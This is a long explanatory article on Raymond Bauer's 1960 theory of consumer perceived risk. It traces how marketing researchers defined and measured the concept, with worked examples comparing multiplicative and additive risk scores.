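# Bauer's theory of consumer perceived risk and its use for new technologies of uncertain safety

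## Bauer's 1960 proposal

Perceived risk is the risk a consumer believes a choice carries, which may differ from its measured risk. Marketing researchers use the concept to explain why people hesitate over some purchases, keep buying a familiar brand, ask a friend before spending money, or turn down a product that experts consider safe. Besides injury, a buyer may fear wasting money, getting something that does not work, or looking foolish in front of other people. The idea grew out of conversations about ordinary shopping, including for soap and paper tissues. Researchers have since applied it to bank accounts, investments and, more recently, self-driving cars, whose danger people have to judge before there is a long safety record.

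Raymond Bauer, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, brought the concept of perceived risk into marketing with *Consumer Behavior as Risk Taking* (1960), a paper for the American Marketing Association's national conference in Chicago that June. He proposed that researchers study consumer behaviour as a form of risk taking. In the paper's central sentence, he wrote that any action of a consumer has consequences "which he cannot anticipate with anything approximating certainty", and that some of these are likely to be unpleasant (quoted in Hartman's 1989 dissertation, *Using Perceived Risk as a Mediator Between Product/Service Features and Evaluative Judgment*).

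Bauer attributed risk to "any action" of a consumer, not only to dangerous or expensive purchases. On his account, buying a packet of soap involves risk in the same sense as buying a car, because either buyer could be disappointed and cannot rule it out beforehand. This breadth let researchers apply the idea to almost anything people buy. Since every purchase involves risk in this sense, the useful question became how much risk a given buyer sees in a given purchase.

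Bauer did not expect a stir. He hoped that the proposal would attract a few researchers and practitioners and at least survive its infancy.

### Where the idea came from

Bauer (1916–1977) came to marketing late and by an unusual route. Between 1935 and 1944 he worked as a shipping clerk, foundry labourer, materials tester and chemical analyst, according to the sociologist Mark Field's obituary in *News of the Profession*. After the war he joined Harvard's study of Soviet society and ran the European side of a large project that interviewed refugees about daily life under Stalin. According to SNAC's archival catalogue entry, *Raymond A. Bauer papers, 1941-1980*, he took his doctorate at Harvard in 1950 and moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1953.

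At MIT, Bauer studied what he called imaginary audiences. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool (1977), in *News and Notes*, described the finding that people who are making up their minds hold conversations in their heads, and that their conclusions depend partly on how they expect the imagined listeners to react. The shopper who worries about what her friends will think seems to be doing something similar, though Bauer's obituarists do not draw the connection.

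Harvard Business School hired Bauer in 1957 as a visiting professor to help its faculty apply the behavioural sciences to business problems. That year Vance Packard published *The Hidden Persuaders*, a best-seller about advertisers who used psychology to influence shoppers without their noticing. In December 1958, Bauer told a Harvard society that people ought to drop the "hysteria" about psychological persuasion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Fear over hidden persuaders is exaggerated* (1958). He held that audiences actively look for messages, judge them, use them and pass them on. A theory of consumers as risk takers fits that view well, because people who fear a bad purchase have a reason to look for information.

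Bauer based his paper largely on interviews by Donald Cox, a colleague at the school. In the autumn of 1959, Cox held long, open-ended interviews with two consumers to look more closely at how people shop. Hartman, who traces the concept of perceived risk to these interviews, reports that the consumers repeatedly expressed concern about how a purchase would turn out. They worried that products might not work or might waste money, and about what other people would think of the purchase or the buyer. Cox was surprised that they worried even about soap and tissues. They either did something to reduce the feeling of risk or avoided the purchase, and Cox came to see perceived risk as central to consumer behaviour.

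Interviews with two people are very little evidence. They can show that a worry exists and what it is like, but not how common it is or how much of anyone's shopping it explains. Bauer was offering a way of looking at consumers, and his modest hopes for it seem about right given his evidence.

### Perceived and objective risk

Bauer insisted that he meant only perceived risk. According to Hartman, his reason was that people can respond to risk and deal with it only as they perceive it.

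Wilson (1982), summarising Cox's work in a thesis on cheap everyday goods, names hair colouring as a product whose perceived risk can be high although its price is low. The price is the smaller part of the buyer's possible loss, because if the colour goes wrong she has also wasted her time and must either be seen with the result or pay someone to correct it.

Suppose a shopper believes a dye has a one-in-four chance of a bad result, while the manufacturer's tests on many volunteers found a bad result in one case out of fifty. Her estimate is part of the perceived risk, and the manufacturer's figure is part of the objective risk, meaning the chance and size of harm as estimated from records or by experts. If she does not buy the dye, her own estimate explains why. The manufacturer's figure may be accurate, but it did not affect her decision because she had never heard of it.

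Perceived risk can also be lower than objective risk. Another buyer may never have heard that hair dye can cause an allergic reaction. She perceives no risk of one, so the danger does not affect what she buys. Her objective risk is still the same as that of anyone else with her skin, and the dye can give her a rash. Bauer's argument is about what explains a choice, while the outcome of that choice still depends on objective risk.

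The word "objective" is a little too strong. Hansen, Geersbro and Pico Larsen (2017), in *How the interplay between subjective and objective financial risk influences consumers’ expectations*, define the subjective risk of a financial product as the level consumers perceive and its objective risk as the level financial authorities state. By that definition, the objective figure is also a judgement, though a better informed one. It is usually an average as well, so a buyer whose belief differs from it is not necessarily mistaken. A buyer who bleached her hair last month, for example, may be right to think that one in fifty is too low for her.

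Perceived risk and objective risk are also related. A buyer's beliefs come partly from past purchases, friends' bad experiences, warning labels and news reports, all of which partly reflect how often things go wrong. Perceived risk may therefore move closer to the objective figure over years of use. A new product has not been used long enough for this to happen, and there may not yet be an objective figure for it.

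### Expected value, expected utility and Knight's distinction

Economists had an account of choice under risk well before 1960, and much of the later argument about perceived risk draws on it. Its simplest tool is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected value is p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + ….

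Suppose the dye costs 10 dollars, a good result is worth 40 dollars to the buyer, and a bad one will cost her 80 dollars at a salon. A good result then leaves her 30 dollars better off, and a bad one leaves her 90 dollars worse off. If she believes the chance of a bad result is one in four, the expected value of buying is 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 90, or zero. At the manufacturer's figure of one in fifty, it is 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 90, or a gain of 27.60 dollars. Only the probability differs between the two calculations, and it determines whether she has a clear reason to buy.

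However, money is a poor measure of some losses, and people often mind a large loss more than in proportion to its size. Expected utility therefore replaces each sum of money with a utility, a number for how much the outcome matters to the particular person. If she rates the good result +3, the ruined hair −12 and leaving the box on the shelf 0, then at a one in four chance of ruined hair the expected utility of buying is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 12 = −0.75, so she should leave it. At one in fifty, the expected utility is +2.70, and she should buy. The night before a wedding she might rate the ruined hair −200, and then even a one in fifty chance would be too high.

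Like expected utility theory, Bauer's proposal considers how likely outcomes are and how much they matter, and the two-component model of perceived risk later combined the same two factors. But according to Hartman's summary, Bauer thought consumers have too little information about how a purchase will turn out to decide in a fully rational way, and he did not describe them as calculating expected utility. Expected utility also combines good and bad outcomes in a single number, whereas research on perceived risk has mostly been about the bad ones.

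The buyer needs a probability for all of these sums. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A person faces risk when the probabilities are known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases, as with an insurer's fire claims. A person faces uncertainty when there is no sound basis for a probability. The manufacturer with its volunteers faces risk in Knight's sense. A buyer looking at a new formula that no one has tried faces uncertainty, and her "one in four" is closer to a hunch than a measurement.

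Marketing researchers mostly dropped Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty and used "perceived risk" for both. This was fairly reasonable, because a shopper almost never knows the probabilities, even when someone else does, so the two situations look much the same to her. James Taylor reasoned similarly in his 1974 theory of consumer risk taking. He held that choice is the central problem of consumer behaviour and that nobody can know the outcome of a choice until later, so the consumer has to deal with "uncertainty or risk". Hartman notes that Taylor regarded the two as equivalent.

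Some economists also had doubts about Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 remark that "it is not clear how much is gained by the distinction", since people seemed to react to Knight's uncertainties in much the same way as to ordinary risks. The statistician Leonard Savage went further in 1954, showing that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency behaves as if they had a definite probability in mind for every outcome, even where no record exists. If real people met those conditions, a separate category of uncertainty would not help explain their choices.

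Ellsberg attacked that last step in his own paper, written about a year after Bauer's talk. He argued that many sensible people break Savage's conditions because they prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. He called this uncertainty about the probabilities ambiguity. Marketing researchers could ignore it with little harm when they studied soap and tissues, because a wary buyer could try the product once and know. But one trial tells a buyer almost nothing about the safety of a product whose failures are rare and serious. *Consumer perceived risk* (Mitchell, 1999), a review of thirty years of the research, still treated the difference between risk and uncertainty as a matter of debate, along with the difference between subjective and objective risk.

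### Cox's 1967 volume

Bauer's conference paper had only two interviews behind it and could easily have been forgotten. Cox did much to prevent this by editing *Risk taking and information handling in consumer behavior* (1967), a collection of twenty-four papers from a research programme that had run for seven years at Harvard Business School. The book has a bibliography of more than twenty-five pages and includes Cox's full account of his two consumers. It also reprints Bauer's paper, which many later authors cite from there.

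Among the contributors other than Bauer and Cox, later researchers drew most on Scott Cunningham. He asked people directly about the risk they saw in particular products, and found that they saw some even in dried spaghetti and toilet paper. He also studied whether people who see more risk in a product are more loyal to one brand and talk about the product more with others. Johan Arndt studied how word of mouth affected the adoption of a new food product. Stuart Rich and Cox studied telephone shopping, where buyers order without seeing or handling the goods.

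These studies share the subject named in the second half of the book's title, what people do with information. Cox and his colleagues used perceived risk to explain why people bother with information at all. In Wilson's summary, the amount of risk a person feels depends on how confident she is of the result, how much the goal matters, how heavy the penalty for failure would be and how much she has committed to the purchase. When the risk exceeds the level she accepts, she acts, usually to reduce it. The buyer of hair dye might try it on one lock of hair, choose a well-known brand or ask a friend who has used it. Wilson adds that people look for information when they are uncertain and may end up more uncertain than before.

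Others could test this, unlike Bauer's sentence on its own, because it turned a remark about all consumers into predictions about which ones would ask around or stick to a brand, and for which products. *Perceived Risk, Information Processing, and Consumer Behavior* (1969), a review of the book in the *Journal of Business*, described it as an example of what only a systematic and enduring research programme can achieve, and credited Bauer with the idea of the active audience that had started the programme. Researchers elsewhere were soon using perceived risk to study how people choose stores and brands, and which ways of reducing risk they prefer.

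However, the programme studied a narrower range of products than its theory covered. Much of the research concerned cheap household goods, for which buyers could fall back on established brands and see results within days. A concept that worked for these goods might not work for a product that could kill its user, or one that none of the buyer's friends had tried.

The programme also left the concept loosely defined. Cunningham and Cox defined perceived risk slightly differently, and later researchers added their own definitions. In a 1975 review of the field, Ivan Ross complained that the definitions varied so much between studies that the results were hard to combine. Hartman quotes Ross and also Grahame Dowling, who still called perceived risk a "fuzzy" concept in 1986.

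## What perceived risk means

Researchers agree that perceived risk concerns possible losses as the buyer sees them. They disagree about whether a buyer perceives more risk when she becomes surer of a loss or when she becomes less sure of what will happen. Much of the vagueness that Ross and Dowling complained about comes from this disagreement. It makes little difference for many everyday purchases, but it matters a great deal when a buyer is sure that a product is bad, or when the possible harm is terrible but extremely rare.

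### Chance and danger

In a 1964 book on risk taking, the psychologists Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach split risk into chance, which is how probable a bad outcome is, and danger, which is how severe it would be. For someone buying hair dye, having a wedding the next day raises the danger but not the chance.

Cunningham and Cox, in the Harvard volume of 1967, also divided perceived risk into two parts. These were the amount at stake, meaning what the buyer would lose if things turned out badly, and how certain she felt that they would. According to Wilson, Cox allowed for doubt about the buyer's own goals as well as about the brands. A man buying a suit for a new job may not know whether he wants to stand out or fit in, and information about suits won't settle that. For Cox, the things at stake included money, time, effort, what the product was supposed to do and how other people would react.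 He did not say how to combine the two parts.

In James Taylor's 1974 version, consumers are unsure both whether the outcome will be bad and how much a bad outcome would matter. This uncertainty makes them anxious, and they try to reduce the anxiety. Trusted advice helps with their doubts about the outcome, and buying the cheaper model limits what they can lose. Taylor's theory thus separates the judgement of risk from the anxiety it produces, a distinction that not all later researchers made.

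### A brand that is certain to be bad

Cunningham preferred the term "uncertainty" to "probability", arguing that consumers rarely know the probabilities. Several later researchers replaced uncertainty with the probability of loss, sometimes without noting the change. Wilson points out that the two give opposite results when a loss is certain. Perceived risk is then at its highest if it rises with the probability of loss, but at its lowest if it rises with uncertainty, which is greatest when the buyer has no idea what will happen.

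Suppose a decorator is considering three paints. She believes the white has a 10 per cent chance of peeling, the grey 50 per cent and the green 100 per cent. If perceived risk means the probability of loss, the green paint is the riskiest. If it means uncertainty, the grey paint is the riskiest, because she is least sure whether it will peel, and the green paint carries no risk, because she is certain it will.

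J. Paul Peter and Michael Ryan argued in 1976 that this cannot be right, as Peter had with Lawrence Tarpey a year earlier. The decorator will obviously avoid the green paint, but perceived risk cannot explain why if the paint carries none. Peter and Ryan therefore defined perceived risk as the expectation of losses, or of negative utility, so that it depends on how much a loss matters to the person. In their example, a car that costs 1,200 dollars a year to run is a heavy expense for a buyer of modest means and hardly noticeable to a wealthy one.

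Wilson thinks the two sides had different decisions in mind. Peter and his co-authors asked how risky it would be to buy one particular brand, while Cunningham asked how risky it is to choose among several, where knowing that one brand is bad makes the choice easier. The decorator with three paints on the shelf is better off knowing that the green one is bad. If it were the only paint in the shop and she had to paint the house that day, it would be a terrible choice.

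Each definition seems to suit a different kind of study. Wilson recommends defining risk as uncertainty in research on information, because new information can change how uncertain a buyer is. Probability of loss fits better where people accept or reject a single product, as they often must with a new technology. But this definition counts a sure loss as risky, while in ordinary English it is just a bad purchase. Wilson also observes that Peter and Tarpey's measure comes very close to a measure of negative utility. Perceived risk could then come to mean everything a buyer dislikes about a product.

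### Risk as an expectation of loss

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Risk and Regret on Marketing Exchanges* (1985), Robert Stone defined risk much as Peter and Ryan did, as a subjective expectation of loss. He held that the more certain a person is of a potential loss, the more risk she sees in the purchase.

In the dissertation, Stone compared his measure with others from the marketing literature, including one that multiplied uncertainty by consequences and another that added up the buyer's uncertainty about several separate issues. The measures did not correlate, so a buyer who scored high on one was no more likely than anyone else to score high on another. If that result is general, researchers studying "perceived risk" were measuring different things, as Ross had suspected ten years earlier.

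Stone also found that only his own measure, expectation of loss, related to attitudes and intentions as he had predicted. This supports his measure less than it seems to, because people who expect to lose by a purchase are almost bound to think badly of it and not plan to make it. A measure of uncertainty might fail the same test and still be good at predicting who asks a friend for advice.

Stone also proposed treating the loss from *not* buying separately, and called it regret. Someone who hesitates over a flat may worry both that it has damp and that another buyer will take it. The data supported his view that regret is not simply the reverse of risk. In Bauer's theory, by contrast, consumers seem to face risk only when they act.

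Stone's definition, in which risk grows with certainty of loss, does not easily account for very rare fatal failures. If a pressure cooker kills one buyer in ten million, a buyer who knows the figure is almost certain that nothing will happen to her, so by this definition she should perceive almost no risk. Many people would still find the cooker alarming.

Multiplying chance by danger works better, but only if the buyer can put a number on the danger. If a toaster has a one in ten chance of wasting her 50 dollars, chance times danger is 5 dollars. The cooker, with its one in ten million chance of killing her, would match that only if she counted her death as a loss of 50 million dollars. Hardly anyone could say whether that figure is right for them. She would also have to respond to the difference between one in ten million and one in a million, which most people cannot feel even though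 it changes the result tenfold.

There is some evidence that people do not weigh the two parts like this. In a 1975 experiment that Wilson describes, James Bettman asked 60 students how risky they found hypothetical purchases with different levels of certainty and danger. When there was a great deal of danger, the level of certainty hardly affected the answers. The purchases were imaginary, however, and Wilson suspects that the phrase "a great deal of danger" already implies that harm is likely, so the students may have taken the chance of harm into account when they read it.

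### Kinds of loss

Cunningham asked users of headache remedies, fabric softener and dry spaghetti what problems or dangers they might find in an unfamiliar brand. The pattern of worries differed by product, and only health concerns came up for all three. By his measure, 24 per cent of headache-remedy users perceived high risk, compared with 6 per cent of fabric softener users and 1 per cent of spaghetti users.

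In 1972 Jacob Jacoby and Leon Kaplan drew on the existing literature and some imagined purchases to sort such worries into five kinds of loss: financial, performance, physical, psychological and social. Ted Roselius had identified a sixth, loss of time, in 1971, and Jacoby and Kaplan acknowledged it in a footnote. Most later researchers use all six.

In *Attitude and Risk*, Stone and Mason (1989) wrote statements for each kind of risk in buying a personal computer for the home, which was still an unusual purchase. They sent the statements to 280 alumni of a business programme for executives. The right-hand column paraphrases some of the statements.

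| Kind of loss | What the buyer could lose | Worry about a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Money | I would not get my money's worth |
| Performance | The benefit she bought the product for | It would not be dependable |
| Physical | Health or safety | It would cause eye strain, backache or bad sleep |
| Psychological | Peace of mind | The thought of buying it makes me anxious |
| Social | Other people's good opinion | People whose opinion I value would think me foolish |
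| Time | Time and convenience | I would spend too long learning to use it |

Jacoby and Kaplan asked 148 students about twelve products. Performance loss and financial loss were the main predictors of how risky a product seemed overall, and Jacoby and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the study two years later. The ranking of losses surely depends on the products, and physical loss ought to rank much higher for something that could kill its user.

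It is also unclear whether the six kinds of loss are separate. When Peter and Tarpey analysed judgements about cars, financial, performance, physical and time losses formed one group, and social and psychological losses formed another. In his dissertation, Stone expected physical loss to be separate from the rest, but it was not.

Stone and Grønhaug (1993), in *Perceived Risk*, found that the six kinds of risk together account for a very high fraction of overall perceived risk, and that five of them act through the sixth, psychological risk. In their view, the fear of wasting money on a computer makes a buyer uneasy, and her unease makes the purchase seem risky.

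This may be how people judge risk, but the wording of the questions could produce a similar result. The psychological statements from 1989 are about discomfort, unwanted anxiety and unnecessary tension, which are feelings that any of the other losses might cause rather than a separate kind of loss. One of the statements about overall risk was about whether the thought of buying caused concern about "some kind of loss", which is nearly a question about anxiety. If the 1993 statements were similar, we should expect psychological risk to come between the other kinds of risk and the overall judgement. Taylor had already put anxiety after perceived risk in his theory, which seems a more natural place for it.

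This list is not complete. William Zikmund and Jerome Scott began with a long list of possible problems, instead of fixed categories, in their study of colour televisions, lawn furniture and stationery. Buyers of televisions and furniture worried about missing out if the product went out of style, and a major worry for stationery buyers was frustration in the shop. In *Consumer evaluation of perceived risks for goods and services*, Bendixen and Gault proposed adding specification risk and the risk of loss of control for services. People who dislike being driven by somebody else show the second kind, which is not quite the same as fear of a crash.

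### Inherent and handled risk

A buyer can think a class of products risky and still buy from it regularly without worrying. Bettman accounted for this by distinguishing inherent risk, the risk a buyer sees in a class of products, from handled risk, the risk that remains when she chooses a brand in her usual way. In Wilson's example, a shopper may associate a great deal of risk with aspirin in general, but if she knows that one or two brands are reliable, little of that risk remains when she chooses one.

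Bettman (1973), in *Perceived Risk and Its Components*, tested the distinction between inherent and handled risk on nine types of product, including margarine and fabric conditioner. To measure inherent risk, he asked 123 women to imagine a store where all the brand labels were covered, and to judge which products were riskier. For handled risk, they imagined shopping in their usual store. Inherent risk was higher than handled risk. It depended mainly on how important it was to choose a satisfactory brand, and slightly on how many brands were acceptable. Handled risk depended mostly on inherent risk and, to a lesser extent, on how much the shopper knew.

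The covered labels are an odd way to measure inherent risk because, as John Vann objected in 1983, people form their view of a class of products through experience with particular brands. The shoppers who could judge the riskiness of aspirin in general had already found an aspirin they trusted, so they had no inherent risk left to report. Bettman seems to have measured how much these women thought their brand knowledge reduced their risk, which is useful to know but different from the risk a complete beginner would perceive.

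Peter and Ryan matched one part of perceived risk, the importance of a loss, to inherent risk, because it varies between people but hardly between brands. They matched the other part, the probability of a loss, to handled risk, because brands differ in it. Lumpkin and Dunn found in *Perceived Risk As A Factor In Store Choice* that consumers' handled risk also differed between kinds of retailer selling the same sort of goods.

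The distinction between inherent and handled risk matters when interpreting survey results. Cunningham asked about a brand the respondent had never used, which Wilson counts as a question about inherent risk, although shoppers nearly always know some of the brands. Someone considering the first product of a new kind has no familiar brand to rely on, only the reputation a company may have earned with other products. Their handled risk may therefore be almost as high as their inherent risk.

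### Risk attitude, involvement and uncertainty

How much risk a person sees in something differs from how she feels about taking risks, though economists have often treated the two as one. Holzmeister, Huber and Palan (2021) note that many utility models define risk only indirectly, through the curvature of a person's utility function. Such a model classes her as risk-averse if she turns down a fair bet, whether she saw more risk in the bet than other people did or disliked the same risk more.

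In *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (1997), Weber and Milliman measured perceived risk separately from preference in an experiment on train journeys. They asked 54 people at the University of Chicago who had commuted by train to imagine that their usual journey took an hour. Each person then compared pairs of trains that had the same average arrival time, but one train's arrival time could vary more than the other's. In half of the pairs the trains were never slower than the usual one, and in the other half they were never faster. For each pair, the commuters said which train they preferred and, at a different point in the interview, which was riskier.

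When the trains were slower than usual, commuters chose the more predictable one 62 per cent of the time. When the trains were faster, they chose the less predictable one 61 per cent of the time. Their views of the risk also changed, so their choices alone do not show that they became more adventurous. When the trains were slower, they judged the less predictable one riskier in 85 per cent of cases. When the trains were faster, they judged the more predictable one riskier in 34 per cent of cases, apparently because it offered less hope of a big saving.

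Weber and Milliman then classified each commuter by whether she tended to prefer the trains she found riskier. On this measure, 76 per cent fell into the same class for faster and slower trains, compared with about 35 per cent expected by chance given the class sizes. When the classification used the shape of their utility functions, only 22 per cent did so, compared with about 26 per cent expected by chance. So the utility functions showed no stable attitude to risk, while preference for perceived risk looks like a fairly steady trait, at least among these 54 people when a few minutes on a train were at stake.

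Weber and Milliman left "riskier" undefined, so a commuter could call a train risky because it will probably save her only ten minutes. She would be describing a missed gain, which is closer to Stone's concept of regret than to anything in Cunningham or Cox.

The distinction applies to people as well as situations. Weber and Milliman cite a 1988 study by Arnold Cooper and colleagues, who found that entrepreneurs were overly optimistic about the risks of their ventures compared with other managers, but did not like risk more. Better information might make such a person more careful, but it would do little to deter someone who saw the risk clearly and wanted it.

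Involvement, or how much a product matters to a person, is also easy to confuse with perceived risk because both lead people to look for information. *A Macro Analysis of the Relationship of Product Involvement and Information Search* (2000) compared products rather than individual consumers. A product's importance to people was linked to information search entirely through perceived risk, while their enjoyment of it was linked to search directly. For example, a wine lover might read about wine because she enjoys it, while someone buying a boiler might read about boilers because he is afraid of choosing a bad one.

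Perceived risk is also closely related to a person's overall opinion of a product. In their computer survey, Stone and Mason found a correlation of −0.48 between risk and attitude, so people who saw more risk tended to think less well of buying, but not always. They concluded that the two are distinct but share some beliefs, since any drawback of a computer is both a possible loss and a reason to dislike the idea of buying one.

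None of these definitions counts uncertainty as perceived risk unless a loss is possible. Someone opening a birthday present, for example, does not know what is inside but has nothing to lose by finding out. Uncertainty about the odds, which Ellsberg called ambiguity, is harder to classify. Kahn and Sarin, in *Modeling Ambiguity in Decisions Under Uncertainty*, allow for consumers who avoid ambiguity, seek it or do not care. Suppose a patient's best guess is that an old drug and a new one each have a one in fifty chance of causing the same bad side effect, but she is confident only in the figure for the old one. The two-component model gives both drugs the same perceived risk because the chance and the danger are the same. If she dislikes ambiguity, she will still prefer the old drug, and she might well call the new one riskier in a survey.

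Perceived risk, objective risk and attitude to risk are easy to confuse when someone looks calm. Suppose three people are riding calmly in a car whose brakes are about to fail. The man in the back knows nothing about the brakes, so his perceived risk is low although his objective risk is high. The woman beside him knows about them and thinks a crash quite likely, but does not much mind. Her perceived risk is high, and her calm comes from her attitude to risk. Survey questions about tension and anxiety would miss her perceived risk, but questions about chance and danger would not. The driver heard a grinding noise last week and has not thought about it since. If asked, he would say the brakes are probably unsafe, but until then it is hard to say whether he perceives a risk. Cox expected cases like the driver's. He believed that consumers are typically unaware of their feelings of risk and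 might be unable to describe them, and he suggested inferring perceived risk from what people do to reduce it. That method would not reveal any perceived risk here, because none of the three is doing anything about the brakes.

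## How perceived risk is measured and how much it predicts

Few researchers have followed Cox's suggestion of inferring perceived risk from what people do about it. Most ask people to rate a product and combine the ratings into a score. This is quick, but the score depends heavily on how the questions are worded and how the ratings are combined.

### Cunningham's index

Cunningham surveyed about 1,200 housewives in a Midwestern American city by telephone, asking one question about each part of perceived risk. To measure uncertainty, he asked how certain they were that a brand they had not tried would work as well as their present brand (very certain, usually certain, sometimes certain or almost never certain). To measure danger, he asked how much danger there was, compared with other products, in trying a brand they had never used (a great deal, some, not much or none).

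He then reduced each four-point scale to three points, because with four points some groups would have been too small to analyse. He numbered the points from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two numbers:

perceived risk = uncertainty × danger

A woman who scored 2 for uncertainty and 3 for danger had a perceived risk of 6, the product of the two. The only possible scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A score of 3 could belong to a woman who was sure that a new headache pill would work but saw great danger in it, or to one who had no idea whether it would work and saw no danger. A leaflet about side effects might reassure the first woman but would not reduce the second woman's uncertainty about whether the pill works.

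Cunningham admitted that multiplying the numbers was arbitrary, since he had no hypothesis about how the two parts combine. He also built seven alternative scales that weighted the parts differently. None was clearly better at predicting brand loyalty or how much people talked about a product, so he recommended the unweighted version. The weights may hardly matter, or none of the scales may have measured much. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Wilson reports that his attempts to relate perceived risk to many different variables failed almost completely.

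She also objects that the answer options "very certain" and "usually certain" do not belong on the same scale, because "very" describes how strongly a person believes something and "usually" describes how often.

### A score for each kind of loss

Peter and Tarpey, who preferred probability of loss to uncertainty, wrote two questions for each of the six kinds of loss and asked people about brands of car. For social loss, the first question was how probable it was that buying the brand would make friends and relatives think less of the buyer. The second was how important that loss would be if it happened. Both had seven-point scales. Peter and Tarpey multiplied the two answers for each kind of loss and added the six results:

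perceived risk of a brand = PL₁ × IL₁ + PL₂ × IL₂ + … + PL₆ × IL₆

Here PL is the probability of a loss and IL is its importance. If a driver rates social loss 2 for probability and 3 for importance, that loss adds 6 points to the brand's total. If she rates financial loss 5 and 6, it adds another 30. Totals can range from 6 to 294. Unlike Cunningham's index, this method shows which type of loss contributes most to the total.

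Peter and Tarpey gave no theoretical reason for multiplying, and neither did Zikmund and Scott when they used similar questions in 1977. Multiplying had started as Cunningham's arbitrary choice, but by then it was accepted practice.

In 1972 Deering and Jacoby tried asking more questions, ten in all, including how confident people were of judging the product's quality and whether most shoppers could guess how dependable it would be. They calculated three scores from the answers, the first of which was Cunningham's multiplied score. The three scores correlated with each other at 0.87 or higher, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of the agreement was inevitable, because the second and third scores had two questions in common. All three also used multiplication, so their agreement is no evidence that adding would have given the same result.

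### Multiplying and adding

On five-point scales for likelihood and severity, the two simplest formulas are:

product: perceived risk = likelihood × severity

sum: perceived risk = likelihood + severity

Suppose a man is choosing between a gas heater and an electric one. He thinks the gas heater is very unlikely to leak carbon monoxide into the bedroom, but that a leak would be as bad as anything could be. He thinks the electric heater has a fair chance of repeatedly tripping the fuse, which would be a nuisance.

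| | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas heater (A) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Electric heater (B) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

By the product, the electric heater is riskier. By the sum, the gas heater is. The man's answers are the same in both cases.

The two formulas disagree because, for a given sum, a product is smaller the further apart its two factors are. With L for likelihood and S for severity,

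L × S = [(L + S)² − (L − S)²] / 4

The product is (36 − 16) / 4 = 5 for the gas heater and (25 − 1) / 4 = 6 for the electric heater. The subtracted term grows with the gap between the two ratings. A very rare and very grave harm has the widest possible gap, so multiplying its ratings lowers its score the most relative to adding them.

Multiplying the perceived probability of a loss by its perceived severity can understate the perceived risk of products whose worst failure is deadly but extremely rare. A researcher who uses this method could report that shoppers find a car with an unreliable radio riskier than one they fear might, very rarely, kill them.

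Adding the parts also gives an absurd result. The usual argument for multiplying, as Wilson gives it, is that there is no risk if either part is missing. A sum would raise a heater's risk score because a meteorite in the bedroom would be a disaster, even though the heater cannot cause one. However, if the scale starts at 1, respondents cannot answer that a loss is impossible, so the product never reaches zero either.

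Numbering the points from 0 to 4 would solve that problem but could change the ranking. Suppose the shop also has a fan heater, which the man rates 2 for likelihood and 2 for severity. With points numbered from 1 to 5, multiplying the ratings gives 5 for the gas heater and 4 for the fan heater. With points numbered from 0 to 4, the same answers give 0 × 4 = 0 for the gas heater and 1 × 1 = 1 for the fan heater, so the fan heater now ranks as riskier. If the ratings were added instead, both totals would fall by two points and stay in the same order.

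The lowest point on the likelihood scale also covers a huge range. Most people would call both a chance of one in a thousand and a chance of one in ten million "very unlikely", so both would score 1, although the first is ten thousand times as likely.

### How people combine the two parts

The evidence on whether people multiply or add is mixed, and most of it comes from small studies. Bettman tried both in his 1973 regressions on nine types of product, and adding fitted the answers slightly better.

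Bettman's 1975 experiment was a cleaner test of whether people multiply uncertainty by danger or add the two. If they multiply, uncertainty should matter more when the danger is greater, so on a graph with a separate line for each level of danger, the lines should spread apart. For Cunningham's two parts, the lines were almost parallel, as they would be if people were adding, and they came slightly closer together. Bettman also tested his own two parts, the share of brands that are acceptable and the importance of choosing a satisfactory one. Those lines spread apart, but only slightly. He concluded that researchers would do better to re-examine the theory behind perceived risk.

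Psychologists had not agreed either. Lanzetta and Driscoll's 1968 study of risk taking supported adding, and Anderson and Shanteau's 1970 study supported multiplying.

Peter and Ryan tried a third approach in 1976. They thought the importance of a loss varied between people but hardly between brands, so they took it out of the score. Instead, they used it to split 210 business students at the median into those who rated losses as more important and those who rated them as less important. For each brand of car, they then added up only the probabilities of the losses. This sum was more closely related to brand preference than the score that multiplied probabilities by importance, but only among the students who cared more about losses.

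As Wilson reads the paper, Peter and Ryan compared their new score in the high-importance group with the multiplied score in the whole sample. This would have given the new score an unfair advantage, because students who care about losses should be more influenced by them under either formula. A proper test would have applied both formulas to the same students. Wilson also doubts that one overall rating of importance can stand for all six kinds of loss, because someone may care a lot about money and very little about what the neighbours think.

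Even without the flaw, the result would apply mainly to choices between brands. When people are deciding whether to accept the only product of its kind, how much the possible loss matters to each of them could explain a good deal about who buys it. A score that leaves this out would miss those differences between people.

People may also combine probabilities and outcomes differently for different decisions. Joag, Mowen and Gentry (1990), in *Risk perception in a simulated industrial purchasing task*, compared repeated decisions, such as buying 100 personal computers, with single ones, such as buying one large mainframe. People combined probabilities and outcomes much as the product formula predicts in the repeated decisions, but not in the single ones. They also saw less risk in the repeated decisions, although the expected values were the same.

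This is sensible. Suppose every computer has a 10 per cent chance of being useless. A firm that buys 100 small ones will get about ten bad ones and almost never more than twenty, so multiplying the chance by the total price gives a figure close to its actual loss. A firm that buys one mainframe will lose either the full price or nothing, never the tenth of the price that the same calculation gives.

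For the person it happens to, a rare fatal accident is more like the mainframe. She may take the same tiny risk every morning, but she cannot average one death over all the mornings when nothing happened. A company that runs thousands of vehicles can average such losses, at least in its accounts, so it might reasonably multiply the probability of a loss by its size even though its passengers do not. This goes beyond the experiment by Joag and colleagues, which was about company purchases, not safety.

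### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what the researcher means it to measure. Wilson reviewed the field in 1982 and found only one case of a researcher repeating a measure on the same people. Bettman had done this in 1975, but he repeated the measure immediately, when people could presumably still remember their answers. Wilson concluded that nobody had satisfactorily validated any measure of perceived risk.

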